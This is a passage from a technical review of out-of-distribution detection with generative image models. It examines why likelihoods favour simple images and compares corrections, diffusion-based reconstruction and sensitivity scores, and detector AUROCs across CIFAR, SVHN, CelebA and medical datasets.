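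Schirrmeister and colleagues ran a more specific test by applying the Tiny Images ratio to each of Glow's scales separately. At the first scale, subtracting the general model's log-likelihood raised the AUROC on SVHN from 7.0% to 84.6%. If that scale held only features common to all photographs, the subtraction should have left almost nothing, and the AUROC should have been near 50%. At the last scale, which is supposed to hold the content-related information, the same subtraction lowered the AUROC from 92.9% to 83.6%.

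The ratio can therefore detect house numbers largely through fine detail. The main model has learned local statistics specific to CIFAR-10, and these distinguish the datasets once the ratio cancels the shared ones. This supports the claim that shared low-level features cause the reversed ranking, but not the stronger claim that the remaining signal is mainly about content.

Schirrmeister and colleagues also trained an ordinary classifier to distinguish CIFAR-10 from Tiny Images, without using class labels or a generative model, and used its output as the score. It reached 93% on SVHN, 89% on CIFAR-100 and 93% on LSUN. The classifier estimates the likelihood ratio directly, and on CIFAR-100 it did better than any of their generative scores that used no class labels. Using a large, varied collection of other images may therefore explain more of the success than cancelling low-level features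 does.

### Corrections that make detection worse

A correction designed for reversed rankings can harm a detector that already works. With SVHN as the training set, subtracting PNG file sizes reduced Glow's AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 98.3% to 74.4%. The plain likelihood had worked because CIFAR-10 images are busier than house numbers, and the correction removes much of that difference. Schirrmeister and colleagues add that Glow and PNG encode the common features of images differently, so the subtraction also leaves a residue unrelated to the training set. The difference of bounds caused a smaller drop, from 99.2% to 93.9%, in the AUROC of Havtorn and colleagues' four-layer model, also trained on SVHN and tested on CIFAR-10.

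Bomatter and colleagues found worse failures with a flow-matching model trained on CelebA. The PNG correction lowered the AUROC from 72.8% to 22.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 17.9% to 7.7% on SVHN.

These two results are strange. PNG sizes don't depend on the training set, so training on faces should make faces look more familiar relative to CIFAR-10, with or without the correction. But under the corrected score, a face was rated more foreign than a CIFAR-10 photograph in 77.6% of pairs when the model had trained on faces, and in only 61.5% when it had trained on CIFAR-10. The plain likelihoods changed as expected, so the way the experiment computed the correction may have contributed to the discrepancy.

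A score that works with one type of model may fail with another. Xiao, Yan and Amit (2020), in *Likelihood Regret*, observe that many of these scores fail with VAEs. Havtorn and colleagues cite that paper for the damaged-image ratio, whose AUROC on SVHN drops to 26.5% with a VAE. Their own explanation for the general problem is that a VAE's likelihoods for familiar and unfamiliar images overlap more, partly because it reconstructs unfamiliar images surprisingly well.

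Xiao and colleagues propose a different ratio for VAEs. They refit the encoder separately to each test image and measure how much the likelihood bound improves. A large improvement suggests that the original encoder fit the image poorly. Havtorn and colleagues quote an AUROC of 87.5% on SVHN for this score.

Results for the score from *WAIC, but Why?* vary just as widely. The score is the average log-likelihood over several separately trained models minus the variance between them. Its published AUROCs on SVHN are 100% with five Glows, 62.8% with five PixelCNNs and 33.2% with five flow-matching models. Bomatter and colleagues, who obtained the last figure, found that the variance hardly differed between familiar and unfamiliar images.

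### How the papers measured success

Some of the reported AUROCs are higher than a user could expect in practice, because Serrà and colleagues compared OOD images with the in-distribution training images instead of held-out ones, as they confirmed to Schirrmeister and colleagues. A model usually fits its training images slightly better than new ones, so any new image, even one from the in-distribution dataset, scores as slightly more OOD.

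In their own results with Glow and FLIF, unseen CIFAR-10 images had an AUROC of 61.8% when treated as OOD, although the correct value is 50%. The baseline for the 73.6% on CIFAR-100 is therefore 61.8%. With PixelCNN++, the AUROC was 51.4% for unseen CIFAR-10 images and only 53.5% for CIFAR-100.

Havtorn and colleagues had a different problem, which was how to choose k. For each OOD dataset, they report the value of k with the highest AUROC, which was 1 for MNIST and 2 for SVHN. A user who doesn't know the OOD data in advance can't choose k this way. They suggest computing the score for every k and flagging an image if any value is unusual, but they don't report how well this rule works. Checking several scores also raises the number of false alarms.

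Zhang and colleagues left out CIFAR-100 because some of its classes overlap with those of CIFAR-10. This is a fair objection, since even a perfect detector of content might not reach 100%. But methods based on classifier features reach well over 80% on this pair, so there is plenty of room for improvement. Leaving out CIFAR-100 also removes the most direct test of whether the non-local part is semantic.

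Their comparison with Serrà and colleagues also contains a mistake. The CelebA column gives 73.6% and 53.5%, which are the results for CIFAR-100. The correct values are 86.3% and 77.6%, which are much closer to the 94.9% for the full-over-local ratio but still below it.

For the methods that use Tiny Images, the main concern is overlap with the test data. The random million images should include about 125 of CIFAR-100's 10,000 test images, too few to affect the AUROC much. Similar pictures of the same kinds of object are a larger concern than these shared images, at least for the outlier loss.

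Tiny Images includes CIFAR images, and Schirrmeister and colleagues report no AUROCs for a version without them. But this overlap can't easily explain the improvement on SVHN. If the general model has seen some CIFAR-10 images, it should predict them better, which would narrow the main model's advantage and make detection harder.

### Simple images can still rank first

A correction may separate two datasets without removing the bias toward simple images. Using a method inspired by Serrà and colleagues, Lu and colleagues corrected Glow's likelihoods with JPEG file sizes and ranked the CIFAR-10 test images by the corrected scores. The ranking still ran from simple to complex. Its Spearman correlation was 0.96 with JPEG simplicity and 0.98 with the uncorrected likelihoods of PixelCNN++. Lu and colleagues conclude that such corrections can change which images a detector flags without removing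 the bias.

The correlation with JPEG simplicity is surprisingly high for a score meant to remove the effect of file size. The uncorrected PixelCNN++ likelihoods had a correlation of only 0.90. Lu and colleagues don't give the formula for their correction, and they define JPEG simplicity as the *negative* of the file size, so adding it to the log-likelihood would strengthen the preference for simple images instead of cancelling it. Ordinary JPEG also discards detail, so its file size isn't the length of a complete description of the image, which the original method requires. The general warning is reasonable, but this result is not strong evidence against the lossless version.

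### Testing the latent code instead

Bomatter and colleagues (May 2026) examine the noise vector to which a flow-matching model maps an image, instead of the likelihood. For a familiar image, the vector's 3,072 values should look like independent draws from a standard normal distribution. There are enough values to check this for a single image with a statistical test, called a *goodness-of-fit* test.

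Their method, Signal in the Noise, has three steps:

1. The Anderson–Darling test compares the sorted values with a normal distribution. It responds to a wrong average, a wrong spread or a distorted shape.
2. A second statistic looks for dependence between values. It takes the strength of each frequency in the noise vector and divides the standard deviation of these strengths by their mean. Independent noise gives a ratio of about 1, and regular patterns give a higher one.
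3. Each statistic becomes a percentile among held-out familiar images, and the larger of the two percentiles is the final score.

The method needs no second model, no OOD data and no likelihood. The table compares its AUROCs with those of the same model's likelihoods.

| Trained on | OOD images | Likelihood | Signal in the Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 10.5% | 94.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 49.6% | 67.1% |
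| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98.0% | 98.6% |
| SVHN | CelebA | 99.9% | 99.6% |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 72.8% | 91.0% |
| CelebA | SVHN | 17.9% | 98.6% |

Unlike the PNG correction, the test fixes the reversed rankings without worsening results in the cases that already worked. Its scores were also not strongly related to PNG size among CIFAR-10 images.

But neither statistic measures content. The noise vectors of flagged images contained checkerboard patterns or large patches of constant background, low-level structure that the model had failed to turn into noise. The method therefore works by using low-level features rather than cancelling them. An unfamiliar object with ordinary local statistics could still map to ordinary noise. The modest result for CelebA suggests that this happens. Bomatter and colleagues don't report a test on CIFAR-100.

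Plain backgrounds also still cause errors, but now in the opposite direction. The model leaves traces of them in the noise vector even for CIFAR-10 images, so the test flags some of these in-distribution images as out-of-distribution. Bomatter and colleagues suspect that the network's architecture is responsible.

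## Evidence from diffusion models

The low-level argument grew out of work on flows, PixelCNNs and VAEs, but most image generators now use diffusion or flow matching. Some of the explanations don't apply to diffusion models, which have no coupling layers and don't predict pixels in a fixed order. The same failures still occur in the newer models, however. Flow-matching models assign higher likelihood to house numbers than to CIFAR-10 photographs, and the 2026 work on rectified flows found likelihoods that depend on image complexity. Diffusion models also make the cause easier to study, because their likelihood is a sum over noise levels, and the terms at different noise levels depend on different features of an image.

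### A likelihood made of denoising errors

To score an image x, one mixes it with Gaussian noise ε at many strengths, and the network predicts ε each time. Let λ be the logarithm of the signal-to-noise ratio, which is the squared strength of the image divided by that of the noise. Apart from a small term for the noisiest level, the standard lower bound is

log p(x) ≥ constant − ½ ∫ E‖ε − ε̂‖² dλ

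where ε̂ is the network's prediction. Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, turn this bound into an exact identity by adding a term for the network's own approximation error. A diffusion model also has a deterministic version that works like a flow and gives an exact likelihood. For images generated by two CIFAR-10 models, these exact log-likelihoods correlated at 0.996 and 0.999 with estimates made during ordinary sampling, so the choice of method barely affected the ranking.

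The integral explains why fine detail dominates. When the noise is faint and the network can't distinguish it from the texture of an animal's fur, its best prediction is zero noise, which gives an average squared error of 1 per pixel value. Halving the noise raises λ by 2 log 2, so each halving adds ½ × 2 log 2 = log 2 to the integral, or one bit per pixel value. In a clear sky, the network can identify nearly all the variation as noise, so each halving adds almost nothing.

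Under heavy noise, only the rough layout of the image remains visible, so a network must have learned which layouts are common to predict well. But these noise levels contribute little to the total number of bits. Even a network that always predicts the average training image makes only small errors in predicting the noise, because its input is nearly all noise. For familiar images, such a network's errors add about 0.08 bits per dimension across all levels where the noise is at least three times as strong as the variation between images. For a CIFAR-10 image, this is roughly 250 bits out of a total of about 10,000.

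A detector can therefore adjust the balance between detail and layout by weighting some noise levels more than others. As with Glow's last scale, this doesn't quite separate low-level features from meaning, because layout and meaning are different.

### Giving low noise less weight

Goodier and Campbell (2023), in *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, compared the average loss at each noise level. Their model trained on FashionMNIST had lower losses on handwritten digits than on clothing at low noise, but the order reversed as the noise increased. This reversal follows from the low-level argument if heavy noise hides the advantage of plain backgrounds. When they compared CIFAR-10 with SVHN, however, the photographs had higher losses than the house numbers at every noise level.

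Their detector subtracts the average loss over all noise levels from the average over the lowest ones:

score(x) = L_low(x) − L_all(x)

A low score marks an image as OOD, because its loss at high noise is large compared with its loss at low noise. The score resembles likelihood ratios built from two models, but both of its terms come from one diffusion model.

| Trained on | OOD images | All noise levels | Lowest half subtracted | Lowest fifth subtracted |
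|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 78.4% | 98.5% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 94.1% | 96.4% | 95.5% |

The 94.1% is hard to reconcile with the loss curves. If CIFAR-10 images have the higher average loss at every noise level, a detector that flags high losses should do worse than guessing, unless a few images with extreme losses raise that average. The result would make sense if the detector flagged low losses instead. The loss also isn't a likelihood bound, because Goodier and Campbell used absolute errors instead of squared ones and chose weights that rise from 0.5 at the lowest noise level to 1.5 at the highest. They didn't test CIFAR-100, so it is unclear whether the part of the score from high noise levels depends on content.

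More conventional diffusion likelihoods do poorly. Javid and colleagues report an average AUROC of 58.4% over twelve dataset pairs, and 57.6% after correcting for compressed size. Their diffusion likelihood is close to chance on CIFAR-10 against SVHN and reaches only 63.5% when the two datasets are swapped, where Glow does very well. Smoothness alone would produce one very low AUROC and one very high one, so noise in the likelihood estimate may partly explain this result.

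### Cartoons and blurs

Karczewski and colleagues searched for the images that diffusion models give the highest likelihoods. Ordinary sampling removes noise in small steps and adds a little fresh noise after each one. Their sampler does the same down to a chosen noise level, then continues without adding noise. If the data were Gaussian, this would produce the most probable clean image given the noisy image at that level. For photographs the method is approximate but works well in practice. On CIFAR-10, they compared the sampler's images with 512 ordinary samples for each of several noise levels, and no ordinary sample had a higher likelihood.

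They applied the sampler to models of faces (FFHQ) and churches at 256 × 256 pixels, and of ImageNet photographs at 64 × 64. The results depended on the noise level at which the fresh noise stopped:

- Stopping at high noise gave blank images.
- Stopping at moderate noise gave cartoon-like drawings, with clear outlines and flat areas of colour.
- Stopping at low noise gave blurry photographs.

All of these had higher likelihoods than ordinary samples, although the training sets contained no cartoons.

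A plausible explanation is that the noisy starting point fixes whatever is still visible through the noise, and the sampler fills in the rest with as little detail as possible. At moderate noise, the outline of a face is fixed but the skin texture isn't, so the result is a face without texture. The cartoons suggest that the model has learned something about content but still assigns higher likelihoods to images with less detail. They also fit the typical-set account, since ordinary sampling almost never produces them.

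Blurring real photographs had the same effect. Karczewski and colleagues blurred 192 test images of faces at six strengths, and the likelihood rose with each increase. Across the originals and all the blurred copies, likelihood had a correlation of −0.97 with PNG size, so smaller files were more likely. Pooling the images inflates this figure, as it did for the twelve datasets of Serrà and colleagues, so the figure is weak evidence about how likelihood ranks ordinary faces.

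### A Diffusion Transformer on textures

In July 2025, Li and colleagues tested a larger model, a Diffusion Transformer (DiT) trained on ImageNet at 256 × 256 pixels. A DiT removes noise using a transformer, the architecture behind language models. It is a *latent* diffusion model, so it works on a compressed version of each image from a separate autoencoder. The researchers scored images by the diffusion loss, which approximates the likelihood bound.

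The DiT failed badly at detecting images from Describable Textures, a collection of close-up patterns such as stripes, but did fairly well on iNaturalist, which contains photographs of plants and animals. A detector of unfamiliar content should do the opposite, because ImageNet contains many animals and is therefore closer in content to iNaturalist than to Describable Textures. Foliage and fur are visually busy, so iNaturalist images may have higher losses simply because they are hard to denoise.

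Li and colleagues also added noise to individual images and examined the DiT's reconstructions. They used noise steps 49, 98 and 147 on a scale that runs to 249, the noisiest. The DiT often reconstructed the textures accurately, although it hadn't trained on that dataset. Li and colleagues attribute this to an inductive bias towards low-level correlations, like the one in flows. The examples are consistent with that explanation but can't establish it, because the textures also lack objects, and either their local structure or the absence of an object could account for the accurate reconstructions.

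If the explanation is right, compressing the images first doesn't solve the problem. An autoencoder removes some fine detail, but the compressed version still encodes the image's texture and colours, which can dominate the loss.

### When unfamiliar images are easier to denoise

Many diffusion-based detectors use reconstruction error instead of likelihood. They add noise to an image, remove it with the model, and measure how far the result is from the original. The model is expected to reconstruct images better when they resemble its training data.

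Javid and colleagues showed in November 2026 why a perfect model can violate this assumption. Let p be the distribution of the training images and q that of the OOD images. The best denoiser for p, written D_p, maps a noisy image to the average of all the clean images from p that could have produced it, weighted by their probability. D_q does the same for q. The detector only has D_p, but the proof uses D_q to split the error on an OOD image x:

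x − D_p = (x − D_q) + (D_q − D_p)

Squaring this gives the squares of the two parts plus a cross term. The cross term averages to zero, because D_q is already the average of the possible clean images, so the remaining error x − D_q has no preferred direction. The average error on OOD images is therefore V_q + M, where

- V_q is the average squared error of D_q on images from q, and
- M is the average squared distance between the outputs of D_q and D_p on noisy images from q.

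The average error of D_p on familiar images is V_p, so

OOD error − familiar error = (V_q − V_p) + M

M is a square, so it can't be negative, and it grows as the OOD images differ more from the distribution the model learned. But V_q − V_p, which compares how hard each kind of image is to denoise for a model made for that kind, can be positive or negative. The ranking is reversed whenever V_p − V_q is larger than M.

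The Gaussian example from the entropy account shows the effect for a single pixel. The familiar values and the noise each have variance 1, and the OOD values have variance 0.5. Then V_p is 0.5, V_q is 0.333 and M is 0.042. The OOD values are easier to denoise by 0.167, and the mismatch offsets only a quarter of that, so the familiar values have the larger error.

This is closely related to the entropy explanation. Summing the terms over all noise levels, with the weights of the likelihood bound, turns V_q − V_p into the difference in entropy and M into the KL divergence. Reconstruction error therefore has its own version of the likelihood problem at each noise level.

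Javid and colleagues measured the terms on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 against SVHN, the two pairs whose reconstruction errors were most strongly reversed. They trained another denoiser on SVHN to stand in for D_q. SVHN's house numbers were easier to denoise at the noise levels tested, and the mismatch offset only 18% to 51% of this advantage. The sum of the estimated terms was within 8.3% of the observed difference, and within 1.3% at lower noise, so the formula describes these trained networks well even though they aren't perfect denoisers.

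### Two sheets and the space between them

Images of house numbers are easy to denoise because they are smooth. Javid and colleagues also give an example in which neither dataset is smoother. The familiar data lie on two parallel sheets, and the OOD data lie on a third sheet exactly halfway between them. The data vary in the same way within each sheet, so only the direction across the sheets matters.

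Let m be the distance from the middle to either familiar sheet. Under strong noise, the denoiser can't distinguish which sheet a point came from, so it outputs the middle, which is wrong by m for every familiar point and right for every OOD point. In the formula, V_p is m², while V_q and M are zero. Under weak noise, the denoiser can identify the right sheet for familiar points, so V_p falls to zero. But it now moves OOD points to one of the familiar sheets, so M rises to m². The order of the errors reverses when m is about equal to the standard deviation of the noise.

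Something similar may happen at an edge in a photograph. If noise hides the edge's exact position, the denoiser's best guess is an average over the possible positions, which is a blurred edge. The denoiser can therefore have a smaller error on an image whose edge is actually blurred than on one whose edge is sharp.

### Uncertainty as a score

Near the middle of the two sheets, the denoiser's guess is good but its uncertainty is high, because the original point could have come from either familiar sheet. Shoushtari, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EigenScore*, built a detector on this kind of uncertainty. It uses the covariance of the clean images that could have produced a given noisy image. For noise of standard deviation σ added to the image,

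covariance = σ² × (derivative of the denoiser's output with respect to its input)

If a small change to the noisy image in some direction changes the output a lot, the clean image is uncertain in that direction. The method measures such changes and adds up the largest eigenvalues of the covariance, which are the variances along the most uncertain directions. It usually uses three eigenvalues at each of several noise levels.

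In the two-sheet example, this score is higher for OOD points at every noise level, provided that the uncertainty between the sheets is large enough to be among the chosen eigenvalues. On CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, where diffusion likelihoods are close to chance, EigenScore reached an AUROC of 88.4%. With the datasets swapped, it reached 65.2%. The two AUROCs sum to 153.6%, compared with 100% for a score that doesn't depend on the training data. Since the two datasets have similar low-level statistics, the score probably responds to something about objects or their layout. But it isn't clear what, and a direct measure of semantic novelty should not differ so much between the two directions.

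The theory behind EigenScore has a gap. Shoushtari and colleagues prove that D_p makes larger errors on OOD images than D_q would, which means that M isn't negative. They conclude that D_p also makes larger errors on OOD images than on familiar ones, but this doesn't follow because the argument leaves out V_q − V_p, and the measurements on SVHN contradict the conclusion. DUO, which Shoushtari also co-wrote, corrects the claim.

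Heavy noise makes familiar and unfamiliar images harder to tell apart. When a noisy image contains almost no information about the original, the set of possible clean images is the whole training distribution, so familiar and unfamiliar images have the same covariance. Consistent with this, raising the number of noise levels from five to ten lowered EigenScore's average AUROC from 83.4% to 80.8%, and its AUROC on CIFAR-10 against SVHN from 77.8% to 62.7%. The highest noise levels are therefore not the most useful, even though they hide the most low-level detail.

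### Sensitivity inside the network

DUO measures sensitivity at an intermediate layer of the denoiser, because later layers may cancel a useful response before it reaches the output. It makes 32 small random changes to a noisy image, records how the layer's features change, and adds up the three largest eigenvalues of the responses. It then rescales this sensitivity and the reconstruction error using familiar images, and takes their weighted average as the final score.

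A feature's sensitivity can contain information that its value doesn't. In one of Javid and colleagues' examples, a feature equals x for familiar inputs between 0 and 1, and 2(x − 2) for unfamiliar inputs between 2 and 2.5. Its values are spread evenly from 0 to 1 in both cases, so they can't separate the groups. But its slope is 1 for familiar inputs and 2 for unfamiliar ones, which separates them perfectly.

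In trained networks, the best intermediate layers responded more strongly to SVHN than to the familiar images, while the output's sensitivity was about the same for both or lower for SVHN. This suggests that the ease of denoising SVHN's house numbers also affects uncertainty at the output. DUO averaged an AUROC of 89.7% over the twelve dataset pairs, compared with 83.8% for EigenScore, and it needs 197 network evaluations per image instead of 7,000.

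DUO chooses its layer without OOD data, by testing which layer best separates familiar images from copies that are rotated or flipped upside down. This favours layers that respond to layout. Rotating an image by 180 degrees leaves its smoothness and Fourier amplitudes unchanged, so a layer that responded only to those would do no better than chance. However, a layer could also do well on this test by learning that light usually comes from above, without representing any object.

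To look for a more direct link to content, Javid and colleagues sorted the features of familiar CIFAR-10 images into ten clusters. The features tended to be most sensitive in directions that changed an image's cluster. This fits the idea of uncertainty between several kinds of familiar image, as in the two-sheet example. But the clusters came from the features, not from class labels, so they may correspond to backgrounds or colours as easily as to kinds of object.

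### Separating kinds of shift

Other detectors keep the reconstruction but change how they compare it with the original. Projection Regret, a 2023 method, is designed to cancel the contribution of background statistics, much as likelihood ratios do. The remaining signal may not be semantic, for the same reasons as with those ratios. Several methods use LPIPS, which measures the distance between two images in the features of a separate, pretrained network. This can make a detector more sensitive to content, but part of the improvement then comes from that network rather than the diffusion model.

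Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* that a single score cannot identify the kind of shift. They prove that, under mild conditions, different OOD distributions can produce the same distribution of scores. Their method, DISC, therefore compares the noisy image with its reconstruction in several ways at each noise level, covering pixel errors, LPIPS, local structure, texture, frequency content and the stability of the network's internal features.

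They tested whether this list of measurements could identify the type of OOD image. With CIFAR-10 as the training set, the five types were handwritten digits, butterflies, mirrored images, images with black pixels added, and *adversarial* images, which contain tiny changes designed to fool a classifier. With ImageNet, the types were three variants of ImageNet plus CIFAR-10 and MNIST. The table gives the accuracy of a small classifier trained on labelled examples of each type.

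| Measurements | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error only | 38.2% | 39.1% |
| Scores from other detectors, combined | 70.8% | 33.7% |
| DISC | 71.3% | 62.0% |

On CIFAR-10, DISC is no better than the combined scores of existing detectors, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from using several measurements at once. Its advantage is large on ImageNet. For ordinary detection on CIFAR-10, DISC had an AUROC of 82.6%, slightly below the 84.2% of a distance measure on classifier features.

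DISC captures semantic information only indirectly. Most of its measurements describe pixels, texture or local structure, and it can recognise images of handwritten digits by their black backgrounds without representing the concept of a digit. Its classifier also needs labelled examples of each kind of shift, so it can't identify kinds missing from its training data. Within these limits, DISC uses low-level features to distinguish damaged images from intact ones, a task they suit well.

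## Which shifts the detectors catch and which they miss

Low-level features can help a detector or mislead it, depending on how the unfamiliar images differ from the training images. For plain likelihood, the low-level argument and the preference for smooth images together make four predictions:

- Images more complex than the training images get low likelihoods, so the detector catches them.
- Simpler images get high likelihoods, so the detector ranks them as more normal than familiar images.
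- New kinds of object in images of equal complexity leave the detector close to chance.
- Familiar objects in altered images can go either way. The detector catches changes that add fine detail, such as noise, and misses changes that remove it, such as blur.

The table compares these predictions with the Glow results of Schirrmeister and colleagues and, for the altered images, with the flow-matching results of Bomatter and colleagues.

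| Kind of shift | In-distribution | OOD | AUROC of the likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| More complex | SVHN | LSUN scenes | 99.6% |
| More complex | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | 97.9% |
| Simpler | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 8.8% |
| Simpler | CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 10.3% |
| New objects, equal complexity | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 51.7% |
| New objects, equal complexity | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 49.2% |
| Familiar objects with noise | CIFAR-10 | Noisy CIFAR-10 | 100% |
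| Familiar objects with blur | CIFAR-10 | Blurred CIFAR-10 | 20% |

All eight results fit the argument, but the first six are weak confirmation because researchers devised it to explain results like these. Noise and blur are a better test because they change the amount of detail while leaving the objects the same. A likelihood detector would probably rate pictures taken through a fogged lens as more normal than clear ones.

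### Thirteen detectors on twelve pairs

In November 2026, Javid and colleagues compared 13 detectors, three using Glow and ten using diffusion models, on every pairing of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and CelebA. The table gives the AUROCs of the plain diffusion likelihood and their own detector, DUO, along with the median and the best of all 13.

| In-distribution | OOD | Diffusion likelihood | Median | DUO | Best |
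|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 63.5% | 91.9% | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-100 | 66.0% | 94.1% | 99.4% | 99.4% |
| SVHN | CelebA | 63.6% | 93.2% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 50.7% | 89.2% | 100% | 100% |
| CelebA | CIFAR-100 | 67.1% | 88.1% | 100% | 100% |
| CelebA | SVHN | 75.3% | 88.8% | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 54.5% | 75.2% | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 59.9% | 83.4% | 87.2% | 93.5% |
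| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 55.8% | 55.8% | 87.6% | 88.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 48.1% | 72.4% | 83.9% | 87.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | CelebA | 48.4% | 52.0% | 54.4% | 88.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 48.0% | 48.3% | 65.7% | 65.7% |

The medians are highest when SVHN is the in-distribution set and the OOD sets are more complex. They are lower, but still well above chance, when SVHN is the simpler OOD set. Most of these detectors use something other than the likelihood, partly to avoid the reversed ranking.

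The reconstruction error of diffusion models matches the predictions much better than their plain likelihood, which matches only loosely. Used alone, the reconstruction error scored 14.8% with SVHN as the out-of-distribution set for CIFAR-10 and 12.2% with SVHN as the out-of-distribution set for CIFAR-100, but above 99% for all three pairs with SVHN as the in-distribution set.

A detector that avoids the reversal on one pair of datasets may still show it on another. DDPM-OOD, which reconstructs each image from many noise levels, scored 94.4% on SVHN when CIFAR-10 was the in-distribution set. When ImageNet photographs at 64 × 64 pixels replaced CIFAR-10, DDPM-OOD scored 20.8% and DUO scored 95.2%.

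The most surprising row is CIFAR-100 against CelebA. The median detector is barely better than guessing, even though celebrity portraits look nothing like most CIFAR-100 images. One possible reason is that human faces are not entirely new to a model trained on CIFAR-100. Five of the dataset's hundred classes show people (babies, boys, girls, men and women), whereas CIFAR-10 has no such class.

Each of these tests used 500 familiar and 500 unfamiliar images. At that size, an AUROC has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points near 50% and 1.1 points near 88%, so a difference of a point or two between detectors could easily be due to chance.

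### New objects in a familiar style

When CIFAR-10 is the in-distribution set, CIFAR-100 is the hardest test. Eleven of the 13 detectors scored between 47.6% and 61.8%. The other two, EigenScore (88.0%) and DUO (87.6%), both measure how strongly a denoiser responds to small changes in its input.

EigenScore's advantage did not carry over to a similar task with larger images. When Javid and colleagues used human faces as the in-distribution set and animal faces as the OOD set, both at 256 × 256 pixels, EigenScore fell to 53.2% and DUO reached 99.9%. So a good result on the CIFAR pair doesn't show that a method can detect new content in general.

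A high score on a near-OOD dataset can also come from fine detail. With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution set, DiffPath, which summarises how a denoiser's output changes as noise increases, scored 55.4% on CIFAR-100 but 99.3% on TinyImageNet. Both OOD sets show varied everyday things, so new content can hardly explain the difference. TinyImageNet images are shrunk from 64 × 64 pixels to 32 × 32 for this test, which may leave traces that CIFAR images lack. DiffPath's diffusion model was also trained on celebrity faces, so its scores are unlikely to reflect whether an object belongs in CIFAR-10.

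### Why swapping the CIFAR sets matters

Twelve of the 13 detectors do worse when CIFAR-100 is the in-distribution set and CIFAR-10 is the OOD set than when the two are swapped. DUO falls from 87.6% to 65.7%, and EigenScore from 88.0% to 64.2%.

Overlap between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 is part of the explanation. Bhuyan points out that both contain vehicles and animals, and gives trucks as an example of a shared class. The classes are officially distinct, since CIFAR-10's truck class excludes pickup trucks and CIFAR-100 has a class for them, but at 32 × 32 pixels a pickup truck and a lorry can look very similar.

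The same overlap costs more in one direction than in the other. Suppose a detector recognises every unfamiliar image except a share s, which it can't tell apart from familiar ones. Comparisons with those images are coin tosses, so

AUROC = (1 − s) × 1 + s × ½ = 1 − s/2

If CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 shared five classes, those classes would make up half of CIFAR-10 but only 5% of CIFAR-100. The AUROC could reach at most 97.5% with CIFAR-100 as the OOD set, and at most 75% with CIFAR-10.

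Javid and colleagues found a similar asymmetry in recordings of simulated robots. A narrow set came from a moderately skilled controller, and a broad set came from the training history of such a controller, which included similar behaviour among other attempts. With the narrow set as in-distribution, DUO detected the broad set with AUROCs of 86.9% to 99.1% on three kinds of robot. With the sets swapped, the AUROCs were 51.3% to 57.9%, because the narrow set resembled part of the broad one.

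However, overlap can't explain most of DUO's shortfall on CIFAR. Bhuyan also tested a simple nearest-neighbour score on DINOv2 features, which reached 97.6% with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution set and 93.0% when the sets were swapped. The images therefore contain enough information to separate most of CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 in either direction.

Classifier-based detectors show the asymmetry too. Mahalanobis distance, which compares an image's classifier features with the average for each class, fell from 83.0% to 48.3% in Bhuyan's tests. Schirrmeister and colleagues cite a classifier trained with class labels and extra outlier images that fell from 93.3% to 75.7%. A collection with a hundred classes covers more kinds of image than one with ten, so other images are less likely to stand out from it.

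### Medical images

Hospitals may use OOD detection either to find a disease that is missing from the training data or to notice that a scan came from the wrong type of machine.

The brain-scan test by Schirrmeister and colleagues is close to the second use. Its four types of MRI scan, called modalities, show the same anatomy but brighten different tissues. A likelihood ratio raised the score from the plain likelihood's 53.3% to 78.3%, but only when the general model had also trained on the OOD modalities.

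The likelihood may still have differed between modalities, because the 53.3% that Schirrmeister and colleagues give is one figure for all three OOD modalities, and an average can hide opposite results. If one modality were smoother than the familiar one and another busier, their AUROCs could be 20% and 85%, for example, which average close to 50%.

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories*, Abdi, Caetano and colleagues (2025) tested near-OOD and far-OOD detection on six datasets, including images of blood cells, skin lesions, tissue slides and chest X-rays. For near-OOD detection, they left some classes out of training, for example by training only on healthy cases. For far-OOD detection, they used each dataset in turn as the in-distribution set and the others as OOD.

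Their own method adds noise to an image in five steps and records the output of a diffusion model's network at each step. It combines the size of these outputs with how much they change between steps, then checks how common the result is among familiar images. An image counts as OOD if its result is unusually high or low. The table gives average AUROCs.

| Detector | Unseen classes | Other datasets |
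|---|---|---|
| Glow likelihood | 56.3% | 35.4% |
| Typicality score from a flow | 77.3% | 86.2% |
| Diffusion reconstruction error | 75.8% | 77.4% |
| Five-step score, one model per dataset | 77.8% | 98.3% |
| Five-step score, pretrained model | 83.3% | 93.7% |

Glow was worse at detecting images from other datasets than images from unseen classes, although a person can easily tell a blood cell from an X-ray. Its lowest far-OOD result was 9.0%, with COVID-19 chest X-rays as the in-distribution set. This looks like the SVHN reversal in a new setting, but Abdi and colleagues don't report how complex the images are, so the cause is uncertain.

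The pretrained model's training data also mattered a great deal. On unseen classes of blood cell, a model trained on ImageNet photographs scored 59.7%, one trained on blood cells 88.6%, and one trained on tissue slides 89.6%. The score can therefore work even if the model was not trained on the familiar images, as long as it was trained on related ones. Training on all the colour datasets together lowered the result to 77.5%.

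Low-level features may be enough to separate types of blood cell, which differ in colour and grain as well as in shape, so the near-OOD results are not evidence that the model recognises disease. Texture can be part of the diagnosis in microscope images, so the distinction between low-level features and content is much less useful there than in images of dogs and trucks.

### A new object or a failing camera

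Scores that cancel low-level features may miss shifts in those features. Havtorn and colleagues acknowledge that their score, like the others they discuss, relies on the assumption that unfamiliar data differ in high-level features. They write that the scores "would likely fail" if the difference lies in low-level statistics, and suggest that a complementary bound might cover such cases, but leave it to future work.

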